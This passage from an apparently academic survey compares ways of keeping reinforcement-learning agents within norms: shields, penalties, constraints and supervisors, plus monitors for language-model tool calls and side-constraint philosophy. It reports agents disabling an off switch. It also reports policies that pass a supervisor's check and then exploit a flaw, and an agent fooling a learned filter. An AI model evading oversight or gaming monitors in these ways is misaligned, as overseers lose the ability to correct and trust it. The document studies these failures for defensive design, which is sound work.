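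Learning methods that ignore overrides can also fail to avoid damage to the agent, as happened in two small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had published in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, although individual virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two methods avoided it. A learning rule does not distinguish an interruption by a supervisor from damage to the agent, since both replace the chosen action with another.

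A designer can sometimes separate them. If the agent records the action it chose before the whisky took effect, the whisky's damage becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the replacement action depends only on the current state and the agent's choice there. It would not work for the supervisor in the simulation test, who judges an action in reality by what the policy does elsewhere.

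### When the filter is switched off

Langlois and Everitt warn that an agent should not learn to rely on a supervisor's interventions if the supervisor is present in training but absent in deployment. In their simulation test, every policy learned under supervision exploits the flaw when it acts in reality without the supervisor, rather than completing the real task as intended.

This result does not carry over directly to a shield that blocks every violation. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent carries out every action in every state repeatedly, but behind a perfect shield it never carries out the forbidden ones. If the designer credits each reward to the action that actually took place, the Q-value of a forbidden action never changes from its initial value. If all Q-values start at 0, the garden robot learns that the path is worth 5.39, so it would still take the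 path without the shield. But if the designer had given it only the −1 per step and no reward for delivery, every action it had tried would have a negative value. The untried lawn, still at 0, would look best, and the robot would drive onto it once the shield was gone.

With a neural network, the value of an untried action is harder to predict because it depends on how the network generalises from other states. Neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor Pranger and Könighofer tested a shielded agent without its shield, so their experiments do not show how such an agent would behave. In the tiny Pac-Man maze, nearly all the violations that remained after norm-guided training disappeared once the supervisor filtered the agent's actions, so even an agent that has learned the norm can depend heavily on a filter.

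### Penalising interventions

Penalising the agent whenever the filter steps in can reduce this dependence. Suppose that a post-posed shield replaces "lawn" with "path" and that the designer credits the choice of "lawn" with the reward that follows. Both choices are then worth 5.39, so the robot has no reason to stop choosing the lawn. A penalty of 0.1 for each intervention lowers the value of choosing the lawn to 5.29, and the robot chooses the path itself. Without a shield, the penalty would have to exceed 1.71. With the shield, any penalty is enough because choosing the lawn brings no extra reward.

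The robot will also keep to the path after someone removes the shield, as long as it has stopped learning. If it continues to learn and explore, it will eventually cross the lawn and learn that crossing is worth 7.1. Penalties can also make the task itself harder to learn, as they may have done in the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues.

The more serious problem is that an agent can avoid the penalty by avoiding the intervention. In the simulation test, the agent already loses 3 points when the supervisor aborts its task. Under this penalty, evolution strategies produced a policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw. Raising the penalty to 100 points would not change that policy's average reward of 2.7, because the supervisor never catches it. Langlois and Everitt also cite a 2018 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled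 a learned filter into allowing forbidden actions.

Both agents exploited a gap between what the supervisor checked and what it was supposed to prevent. A shield that checks every real action in every state, using a correct model and correct labels, leaves no such gap. An agent behind such a shield can avoid the penalty for interventions only by choosing permitted actions. However, if the norm has exceptions that the agent can trigger, the agent may still do what the norm was meant to prevent.

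## What happens when the model, the labels or the setting change

A designer builds a constraint for one garden, but the robot may end up working in a different one. The ground may be more slippery than the model assumes, or the camera may mistake grass for gravel. A flood may close the path, a situation the owner didn't foresee when writing the rules. A robot that has learned to keep off one lawn may drive across the next. These problems need different fixes, and they affect some of the four methods more than others.

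### When the dynamics are wrong

Shields depend most on the dynamics. A classical shield can tolerate wrong probabilities, because its model contains none, but not a missing transition. In the stop-line example, the car at distance 5 with speed 3 had to brake. If the road is icy and braking doesn't slow the car, it moves three squares and reaches distance 2 with speed 3, too fast to stop. The abstraction left out this transition. The car is now outside the winning region, where the formula for the allowed actions returns an empty set, so the designer needs a fallback rule.

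A probabilistic shield also depends on the probabilities in its model. Suppose the robot can reach the house by crossing a plank over a pond or by going round. Crossing the plank returns 8 points, falling in returns 0, and going round returns 5. The shield allows any action with a risk of falling in of up to 0.15, and its model puts the risk on the plank at 0.1, so it allows the plank. After rain, the true risk is 0.3, twice the limit, but the shield still allows the plank because its model still uses 0.1. The reward doesn't discourage crossing either, since crossing still returns 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average, more than going round.

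A designer who is unsure of the slip probability can give the shield an interval, say from 0.05 to 0.35, and have it plan for the worst case. The shield treats the risk as 0.35 and blocks the plank. This prevents the crashes after rain, but the robot also goes round on dry days, when the risk of 0.1 is acceptable and the plank is worth 7.2 points. It earns 2.2 points less on each of those trips.

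Most of the other methods need less knowledge of the dynamics. The normative supervisor's rules for Pac-Man assume only that a ghost moves one square at a time, and a restraining bolt with penalties found by search needs no model. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm and the method that calculates penalties from a ranking are exceptions, because both use exact transition probabilities.

### Learning the probabilities from data

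An interval can also come from observation. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample each action many times in a simulator and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the method gives these intervals for the plank:

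| Crossings | Slips | Interval for the slip probability | Shield with a limit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.445 | blocks |
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | blocks |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | allows |

After 100 crossings the best estimate is 0.1, but the shield still blocks the plank because the true value could be above 0.15. Learning a whole model requires even wider intervals, because the chance of error applies to all of them together.

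Their shield treats the choice within each interval as the move of an adversary. For every state it calculates the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can secure, whatever probabilities the adversary picks. The agent starts with a violation budget, such as 0.15. Whenever it chooses an action, it must also declare how much budget it will have in each state that could follow. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

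- No state receives less than the lowest risk the agent can secure from there.
- The expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget.

The declarations also avoid the coin-toss problem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent must declare before the toss that it will use, for example, its whole allowance on the left and none on the right.

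Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit for every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that the shield reduces reward less as the intervals narrow. The guarantee applies to the real environment only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. In their experiments, they constructed the intervals to do so with 95 per cent confidence.

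Samples can never prove that a transition is impossible, because a rare and disastrous one may not have happened yet. The designer therefore has to list the possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each. If each has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance that 1,000 samples miss a given one is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With few or a moderate number of samples, shields built on the best estimates alone earned high rewards but often broke the safety limit. The robust shields met the limit throughout. They earned less when data were scarce and approached the results of a shield with perfect information as data accumulated. With too few samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were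 so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

These safety rates come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 6 per cent, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the tests are.

The proof covers uncertainty about the environment only if the environment stays fixed. If all 1,000 crossings took place in dry weather, the interval runs from 0.082 to 0.120, and the shield will still allow the plank in the rain, when the slip probability is 0.3. With only 100 dry crossings, it would have blocked the plank. More data from the old conditions can therefore make a shield less safe under new ones. A designer who expects rain has to collect data in the rain or widen the interval by hand.

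### Exploring while staying safe

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, where falling into the pond is harmless. A robot that must learn in a real garden faces a further difficulty, because it has to cross the plank to find out how slippery it is. If a cautious shield blocks the plank, the robot gathers no data about it, the interval stays wide, and the shield keeps blocking the plank even if it is safe.

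In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a shield that learns its model while the agent learns the task. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the program uses the agent's experience to re-estimate the intervals for these probabilities and computes a new shield.

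An optimistic shield can break the deadlock by judging each action by the lower end of its risk interval. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, this shield allows the action until experience shows that it is too dangerous, whereas a robust shield blocks it. The default version keeps the robust shield but lets the agent bypass it for random exploratory actions, which make up 5 per cent of its steps. When the researchers confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new ones once the shield had found an acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

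This shield offers much weaker protection than a classical one, partly because of the random actions. In addition, almost every action looks too risky at first, so a fallback rule allows the ones that look least risky. The shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken, the weakness that Heck and colleagues identified in earlier probabilistic shields.

The table shows two of the environments. At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip at every step, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity world, it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The lookahead is the number of steps over which the shield calculates risk. The results are averages over 100 training runs.

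| Shield | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| lookahead 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| lookahead 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| lookahead 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| lookahead 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield given the true probabilities and a 100-step lookahead earned a reward of 19.86 in the gravity world, with 4.5 per cent of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield with the same lookahead was about as safe but earned less than half as much because it had to learn the model.

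A robust shield did not always lead to a safer policy. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, about 8 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent soon finds a tolerable route and flies it often. The intervals along this route become narrow, so it looks safer than unexplored routes. The shield then keeps the agent on it even if a safer route exists.

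A third approach starts from a small region known to be safe and enlarges it. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states in which the agent can remain for a given number of steps with high probability. For each action, they estimate the probability of staying in the set and subtract a margin that is larger where data are scarce. They then delete the states where no action has a high enough result, and repeat the process until there are no more states to delete. The algorithm for a classical shield computes its winning region in much the same way.

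The estimate carries over from visited states to unvisited ones because the method describes each state and action by a fixed list of features and assumes that transition probabilities are a linear function of them. The designer has to supply both the features and the initial safe region. Certifying a set with the same data that produced it weakens the guarantee, because the set may look safe in that data by luck. Certification therefore requires an independent sample.

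They tested the method on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain the momentum to climb out. Each algorithm had 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without:

| Learning algorithm | Shield | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 9 | 23 |
| DQN | yes | 30 | 28 |
| Sarsa | no | 9 | 23 |
| Sarsa | yes | 30 | 20 |

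The shield clearly improved safety, while the changes in goals reached are small enough to be due to chance. The safety gain does not confirm the theory, because the theory's central assumption fails in this test and its guarantee does not apply. The car moves deterministically through a continuous range of positions, and a linear model with 108 features cannot represent that movement exactly.

### When the labels are wrong

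All four methods use labels to determine compliance, so detector errors can harm any of them, but the same errors affect a filter and a penalty differently. Suppose the robot's camera randomly fails to recognise the lawn 20 per cent of the time and mistakes the path for lawn 10 per cent of the time.

A filter acts on each label as it arrives. If the robot prefers the lawn, it will cross it on 20 per cent of its deliveries, because the camera fails to label the lawn as lawn that often and the filter does not block it. On another 8 per cent (0.8 × 0.1), the camera labels both the lawn and the path as lawn, which leaves the robot no permitted route.

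Penalties average out over training. With a penalty p, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, crossing the lawn returns 7.1 − (1 − m)p on average, and taking the path returns 5.39 − fp. The robot learns to take the path if

(1 − m − f) p > 1.71

With this camera, the penalty p has to be larger than about 2.44 instead of 1.71. A robot trained with such a penalty takes the path every time, although its detector is no better than the filter's. If the two error rates add up to 1 or more, no penalty has this effect.

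In constrained optimisation, missed violations don't count towards the budget. With the same 20% miss rate, an agent with a budget of 0.25 violations per run can commit about 0.31 (0.25 ÷ 0.8) while the training program records it as within its limit.

Systematic errors are harder to handle than random ones. If the camera always misses grass in the shade, the robot is never penalised there, and training will lead it to the shady part of the lawn however large the penalty is. An agent that trains behind a filter with the same error can also learn to exploit it.

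A single labelling error has a longer-lasting effect when a norm has a deadline. If the camera fails to detect "wiped" when the robot stops at the doormat, the wheel-wiping automaton stays in "muddy", and a shield keeps the robot out of the hall although its wheels are clean. If the camera produces the label "wiped" by mistake, the automaton returns to "clean", and the robot brings mud into the house without any recorded violation.

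The Pac-Man results of Neufeld and colleagues do not reflect such errors, because the labels came directly from the game.

### What a tool call counts as

Recognising facts is harder for agents built on language models, which act by calling tools such as an email program, a file editor or a command line. Engineers have begun to place filters between these agents and their tools. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to delete a file, a rule might check whether the file lies outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user for permission. For agents that write code, checking the condition took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, while their runs averaged 25.4 seconds. Speed is therefore no obstacle, but the paper warns that rules may fit only the cases they were written for.

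ShieldAgent, also from 2025, compiles policy documents into a network of rules with probabilities and checks the agent's sequence of actions against it, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026).

The hard step is deciding what an action counts as. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds moving objects in video from a car's dashboard camera. Because the camera moves with the car, one program first estimates the camera's motion, and another uses this estimate to pick out pedestrians and other vehicles. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In one run, the agent breaks this rule by validating only the final output. A filter that examines one call at a time misses the violation, because each call is permitted in itself and the log does contain a validation.

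To catch this, a monitor has to turn raw commands into facts such as "this call produced the motion estimate" and "that call used it". It needs a labelling function, and the normative supervisor's "counts as" rules for Pac-Man did the same job with only a few positions to consider. VIGIL works in four steps:

1. It converts the agent's calls so far into typed events that record which objects each call produced and used.
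2. It fills in the general rule with the objects of this run, so "validate before use" becomes a rule about this particular estimate.
3. A logic solver checks whether the next call would break the rule.
4. If so, VIGIL blocks the call and reports the events that caused the conflict.

The interpretation has to be independent of the agent, because an agent trying to finish its task may mistake the final check for the required one, and a malicious document may have manipulated the agent. VIGIL cannot see anything that happens inside a script without a separate tool call, and it has to wait until the run ends to judge whether the agent fulfilled a duty to do something later.

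On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms in fewer than 10 per cent of compliant runs. On a 100-point measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, it scored 15.8 points higher than the best competing system.

How often an alarm is correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation and the false-alarm rate is just under 10 per cent. The monitor would catch about 96 violations but also stop up to 990 compliant runs, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but have a higher false-alarm rate, raising an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

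These systems are hard to compare because each comes with its own benchmark and most evaluations concern deliberate attacks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested its own checks, placed just before an agent's actions take effect, and found that they made no significant difference.

### Situations the norms did not foresee

A rule can give the wrong result even when the model and the labels are right. If a fallen tree blocks the path, the robot must still stay off the lawn because the owner made an exception for builders but not for trees, so the parcel stays at the gate. Rules can also allow something they should forbid. If the owner sows a flower bed, the robot may drive through it, because no norm mentions flower beds and the labelling function has no label for them.

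No method can recover an intention that the designer left out of the rules, but the four methods behave differently when unforeseen circumstances bring two norms into conflict. With a shield or a constrained problem, there may be no solution. The normative supervisor still returns an answer, but if neither norm has priority it enforces neither, so an oversight can turn a prohibited action into a permitted one. With a restraining bolt, the agent usually follows the norm that has the larger penalty for violation, whether or not the designer compared the two.

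The supervisor is the quickest to repair, because the owner only has to add an exception for fallen trees, provided the robot can detect them. A shield needs recomputing, and a restraining bolt or a constrained agent needs further training.

Gaps can also appear between rules that are individually sound. Li and colleagues examined 216 runs with tools and instructions published by companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34. One violation exposed a flaw in how NVIDIA's specifications fitted together, and the maintainer acknowledged it.

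### When learned compliance does not carry over

When an agent is trained with a restraining bolt or a limit on expected cost, its compliance afterwards depends on what it has learned, and it may exceed a limit it met on average in training if the mix of cases changes. Suppose an insulin-dosing program causes dangerously low blood sugar in 1 per cent of typical patients and 11 per cent of sensitive ones. If one training patient in ten is sensitive, the average is 2 per cent, which meets a limit of 2 per cent. In a clinic where half the patients are sensitive, the same program causes dangerously low blood sugar in 6 per cent of patients.

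In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested for this effect in simulated diabetes care. They trained agents with eight constrained learning algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patients could decline. Patients differed in how sensitive they were to insulin and how fast they absorbed it, which the agents could not observe. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often violated safety requirements on new ones. This happened in all three types of diabetes treatment and all three age groups tested.

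Kwon and colleagues then added a filter without retraining the policies. It takes the doses that the policy rates highest, combines each with possible meals, and predicts the patient's blood sugar. If a prediction leaves the safe range, the filter makes that dose less likely to be recommended. A neural network makes the predictions by combining several typical patterns of blood-sugar change, which it has learned, to fit the patient's recent data. For the two algorithms named above, the filter increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent.

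This filter makes a dangerous dose less likely but, unlike a shield with a guarantee, does not rule it out. It also stops checking predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, because small errors in that range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. The clinical threshold for low blood sugar is 70, so the predictive check is off when a patient crosses it. Below 60, a fixed rule takes over, blocking all insulin and giving the patient carbohydrates.

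Crowding can have a similar effect to new patients. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents to move among three or six obstacles, then added agents and obstacles on a map of the same size. The baseline methods failed to stay safe as the number of agents grew. The paper's method, which steers agents to stay in states that satisfy the constraints, kept them safe and in most cases reached the goal more often than the baselines.

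When the norms change but the environment doesn't, a supervisor can keep the same policy. This was done when the Pac-Man norms changed from vegan to vegetarian, although that policy won few games under the cautious norms. With restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues trained new agents for each norm base. When they used DQN, they trained for 2.5 million steps under the vegan norm and 10 million under the vegetarian one.

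Neither set of experiments tested a trained agent in a new maze. The supervisor's rules would probably still work there, because they refer to neighbouring squares rather than a particular layout, but they would fail if the new ghosts moved two squares at a time. An agent trained with a restraining bolt would have only its learned responses, which might lead it into a scared ghost in an unfamiliar corridor.

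## Whether filtering actions amounts to respecting a side constraint

A shield removes certain actions whatever their reward, much as a side constraint excludes certain acts whatever their results. This similarity alone does not show that an agent behind a shield respects side constraints.

The claim about side constraints holds only for absolute ones, which have no exceptions. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defines constraints more broadly, as requirements that the worse consequences of the alternatives cannot override on their own, but that further reasons may. Nozick seems to treat rights as absolute, though Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes a passage where Nozick nearly retracts this.

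A shield blocks actions regardless of reward, but one that looks ahead still takes results into account, because it blocks an action for the violations that could follow. Respecting a side constraint may also require more than being unable to violate it.

### One crossing now or five later

On Tarsney's account, a constraint forbids a person from violating it now even if doing so would prevent their own later violations. For example, someone under a constraint against lying must not lie now, even if lying is the only way out of a situation in which they would certainly tell five equally wrong lies.

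Cases in which a violation would prevent the agent's own later violations test engineered agents better than cases in which it would prevent violations by others. A learner penalised only for its own crossings will stay on the path even if crossing the lawn would keep three other robots off it, because it receives no penalty for theirs. It stops behaving like an agent under a side constraint when crossing now would prevent later crossings of its own.

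Suppose the garden robot cannot wait or turn back. If it crosses the lawn now, it reaches a paved road that leads to the house. If it takes the path, it passes through five yards, and the only way out of each is over the lawn.

| Method | Choice at the gate | Total crossings |
|---|---|---|
| ban that checks one step ahead | path | 5 |
| classical shield | none: every action leads to a violation | depends on the fallback rule |
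| learner that minimises violations | lawn | 1 |
| budget of 1 expected crossing | lawn | 1 |
| budget of 3 expected crossings | lawn on at least half of all runs | 3 or fewer on average |
| budget of 5 expected crossings | whichever earns more | 1 or 5 |

Nozick's view requires the robot to refuse the first crossing even if refusing leads to five later ones, and only the one-step ban does this. The normative supervisor works this way because it checks only the next action, the same limitation that let the robot into the yard in an earlier example. An owner who cares about the grass would prefer one crossing to five, but that owner wants the robot to have a goal rather than a side constraint.

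The learner's choice also depends on its discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the five later crossings count for less than one crossing now if the first of them is at least 14 steps away. The learner would then take the path, as Nozick's view requires, but only because it gives little weight to distant violations.

A classical shield gives no guidance on which route to take, because its safety proof assumes that the agent starts in the winning region, and the gate lies outside that region. The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues would allow both routes, since each is certain to involve a violation at some point. The agent would then choose between them based on reward.

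The problem can't arise inside the winning region, because the agent can always continue without a violation. Minimising its own violations and obeying a side constraint therefore both result in zero violations. The shield's guarantee covers only situations of this kind, so an experiment in which a shielded agent commits no violations cannot show which of the two the shield implements.

### When every act carries some risk

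An absolute ban leaves open what to do about an act that might violate it. Huemer considers three policies. The first forbids any act with the slightest chance of being a violation, which rules out nearly everything and would mean a self-driving car could never drive. The second forbids only acts that are certain to be violations, so it almost never applies. The third sets a threshold for the chance of a violation. Above it, the act is wrong however great the benefits, while below it, the benefits may justify the act.

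In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that thresholds give inconsistent verdicts on combined acts. In their example, which Tarsney restates, two skiers are heading down different slopes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots the skier first. The potential shooter may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent threat, and cannot tell whether the skiers know they will set off avalanches.

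Suppose that the threshold is 10 per cent and that each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier, whether or not he shoots the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17 per cent, so he may not shoot both.

A shield that limits the risk of each action has the same defect, because it can allow a series of low-risk actions whose combined risk it would block in a single action. Philosophers' replies to Jackson and Smith correspond to repairs that engineers have tried or could try.

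One reply applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts, as Heck and colleagues do when they limit the risk of a run. Huemer objects that this would make almost any criminal justice system impermissible, because over millions of trials even a very careful court is practically certain to convict someone innocent. If each person instead counts only the risks they have taken themselves, the standard of proof depends on who is judging. A jury that has already convicted one defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

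Shields with a risk budget for the whole run have this feature by design, since the actions they allow depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. This is less odd for a robot than for a jury, because nobody has a claim to equal treatment from one step to the next. But it is arbitrary to set the budget per run. If each run has a 5 per cent risk of a violation, a hundred independent runs have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent risk of at least one.

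Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, so the risks to different people should not be added together. The marksman may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 9 per cent chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face a risk above 10 per cent, the soldier must not shoot the man but may destroy a city, since each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 per cent. A shield with a separate risk limit for every pedestrian would have the same flaw.

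Tarsney defends a threshold and tries to explain where it comes from. In Tarsney's example, someone has a ticket for a match but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. If there was no promise, the match has a value of 20 and the painting a value of 5. If there was one, keeping it has a value of +∞ and breaking it −∞. The table shows how likely each choice is to be worth at least a given amount.

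| Chance of a promise | Choice | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | painting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 49% | painting | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 49% | match | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

At 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing the match. At 49 per cent, the match is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore one half in simple cases, and the infinite values do not rule out every act with a tiny risk. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not accept a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats the result as a minimum standard of caution. That standard would be far too lax for a shield that keeps a robot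 from hitting people.

To handle the skier case, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and permitting any combination of permitted choices. The marksman may therefore shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, as long as he could also have shot either one alone. If he can only hit both or neither, he faces one choice with a 17 per cent risk and must not fire. Tarsney admits that this difference is extremely counterintuitive.

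A designer can produce the same oddity by changing the list of actions. Suppose a road has ten squares, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash, and the robot can stop safely after any of them. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent per action allows every move. If the designer replaces these moves with the single action "drive to the end", that action has a risk of 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent, and the shield blocks it.

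A classical shield tolerates no risk and still lets the agent move, but only because most mishaps are impossible in its model. In effect, the designer has chosen which small risks to ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable states has serious drawbacks in general, because it makes choices depend on how one describes the world and leaves the agent indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

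Huemer's solution is to give up absolute bans. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts against it with weight p × W. The weights of separate risks then add up, and the paradox disappears. A restraining bolt treats risk this way, because an agent that maximises its expected return multiplies each penalty by its probability. But on this view, a large enough benefit can outweigh any violation. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about constraints.

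### When every option is forbidden

When no available action complies with the norms, the normative supervisor picks the lesser evil by counting rule violations. This sounds like Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights", so the constraint may seem to have become a goal.

One condition in Tarsney's definition is that a constraint identifies the acts it forbids without reference to the consequences of the alternatives. The supervisor normally meets this condition. It blocks "north" because going north counts as eating a ghost, whatever would happen if Pac-Man went south. But when every action breaks a norm, whether the supervisor allows "east" depends on how "stop" scores. For that step, the supervisor pursues the goal of breaking as few norms as possible.

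The goal is narrow. It applies only to the current step and never leads the supervisor to allow a violation while a compliant action is available. The supervisor would choose an action that breaks one norm now and leads to five violations later over an action that breaks two norms now and none later. Someone trying to minimise violations overall would choose the second action. The supervisor also still records the chosen action as a violation. When every action breaks a norm, an absolute ban alone can't guide the choice, because it rules out every option equally and the agent has to do something, even if that is only standing still.

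By the same criterion, the probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues does not impose a side constraint, even in ordinary states, because it always compares an action with the safest alternative. A shield with a fixed limit on risk does not make this comparison.

### A shield that works from reasons

In all these cases, the designer decides in advance what counts as a violation. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a "moral shield" that derives its prohibitions from reasons the agent has learned, where a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action.

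The example is a robot that carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge between the robot and the drowning person.

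The robot's reasons take the form of two rules: if someone is on the bridge, wait; if someone is drowning, rescue them. Baum and colleagues process such rules with a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty:

1. The shield generator reads the labels of the current state and finds the rules that apply.
2. It checks whether any single next move is compatible with all the resulting obligations. If there is none, it marks them as conflicting.
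3. It works out which sets of rules an ideal reasoner could follow, dropping any rule that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.
4. If several such sets remain, it picks one at random.
5. The shield allows only moves that could begin to fulfil every obligation in the chosen set.

Suppose the robot has learned both rules but no ranking between them. In the hard case, two sets remain, one with each rule. If the generator happens to pick the set with the waiting rule, the shield blocks the move towards the drowning person and allows the other five moves, including standing still.

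A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, can then object that the robot should have rescued someone because they were drowning. If the shield generator has no rule that drowning is a reason to rescue, it adds one, and it ranks that rule above the rules the robot followed. The robot then chooses the rescue the next time it faces the same conflict. Baum and colleagues call an action justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and morally justifiable if the reasons that actually exist favour it. A robot with a bad set of reasons can therefore be justified, in their sense, in doing something that is not morally justifiable.

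Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested such an agent, with a rule-based program as the judge. The design uses different methods for bans and positive duties. A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people into the river, but a rescue takes several coordinated moves, so the agent needs a trained policy to carry it out. Dargasz sees this as an advantage over the normative supervisor, which she describes as reducing ethics to enforcing constraints.

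In the hard case, the reason-based agent went straight to the drowning person and pushed the person on the bridge into the water on the way. An agent trained with moral rewards waited for the bridge to clear. Both agents rescued everyone who needed it. Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent had only learned how long people take to drown in that simulation, which would not help it elsewhere. The reason-based agent followed a ranking from a judge that did not have this information.

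The ranking did not change when a rescue became less likely to succeed. In a version where the drowning person had a 30 per cent chance of dying after each step, the reason-based agent failed to save them in most test runs. Dargasz considers the agent's neglect of probabilities a serious limitation, but she also sees a benefit in it, because a reward-trained agent might change its behaviour abruptly when the risk of drowning rises from 10 to 11 per cent.

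Whether the robot respects a side constraint depends more on the ranking than on the architecture. The judge taught the robot that it may push one person into a river to reach another, the kind of trade Nozick's view rules out. A judge who agreed with Nozick would reverse the ranking, and the same software would keep the robot waiting at the bridge.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) describes a more recent design with three modules. A moral module derives the permitted types of action from ranked reasons, a decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses how to act, and a guard blocks any choice that does not fit a permitted type. The guard may amount to an ordinary shield.

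Jahn and colleagues illustrate their design with a therapy assistant built on a language model, and leave a full evaluation to future work. The assistant starts with rules to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects, and the assistant acquires a rule to report foreseeable harm, which outranks privacy. If the patient adds that nobody should intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule to follow his wishes, and neither outranks the other. The moral module then permits both courses and leaves the decision to the original agent, which may take its own objective into account. So in the hardest cases, where the norms conflict and nobody has ranked them, the part of the system that pursues the task decides what to do.

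### Conforming to a norm and acting for a reason

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit ethical agents, whose designers constrain them to avoid unethical outcomes, and explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethical values or norms. He reserved "full ethical agent" for beings with the moral capacities of an adult human. An agent behind a shield is at most an implicit ethical agent. The normative supervisor is harder to classify because it reasons explicitly about norms, but the policy it filters does not represent them.

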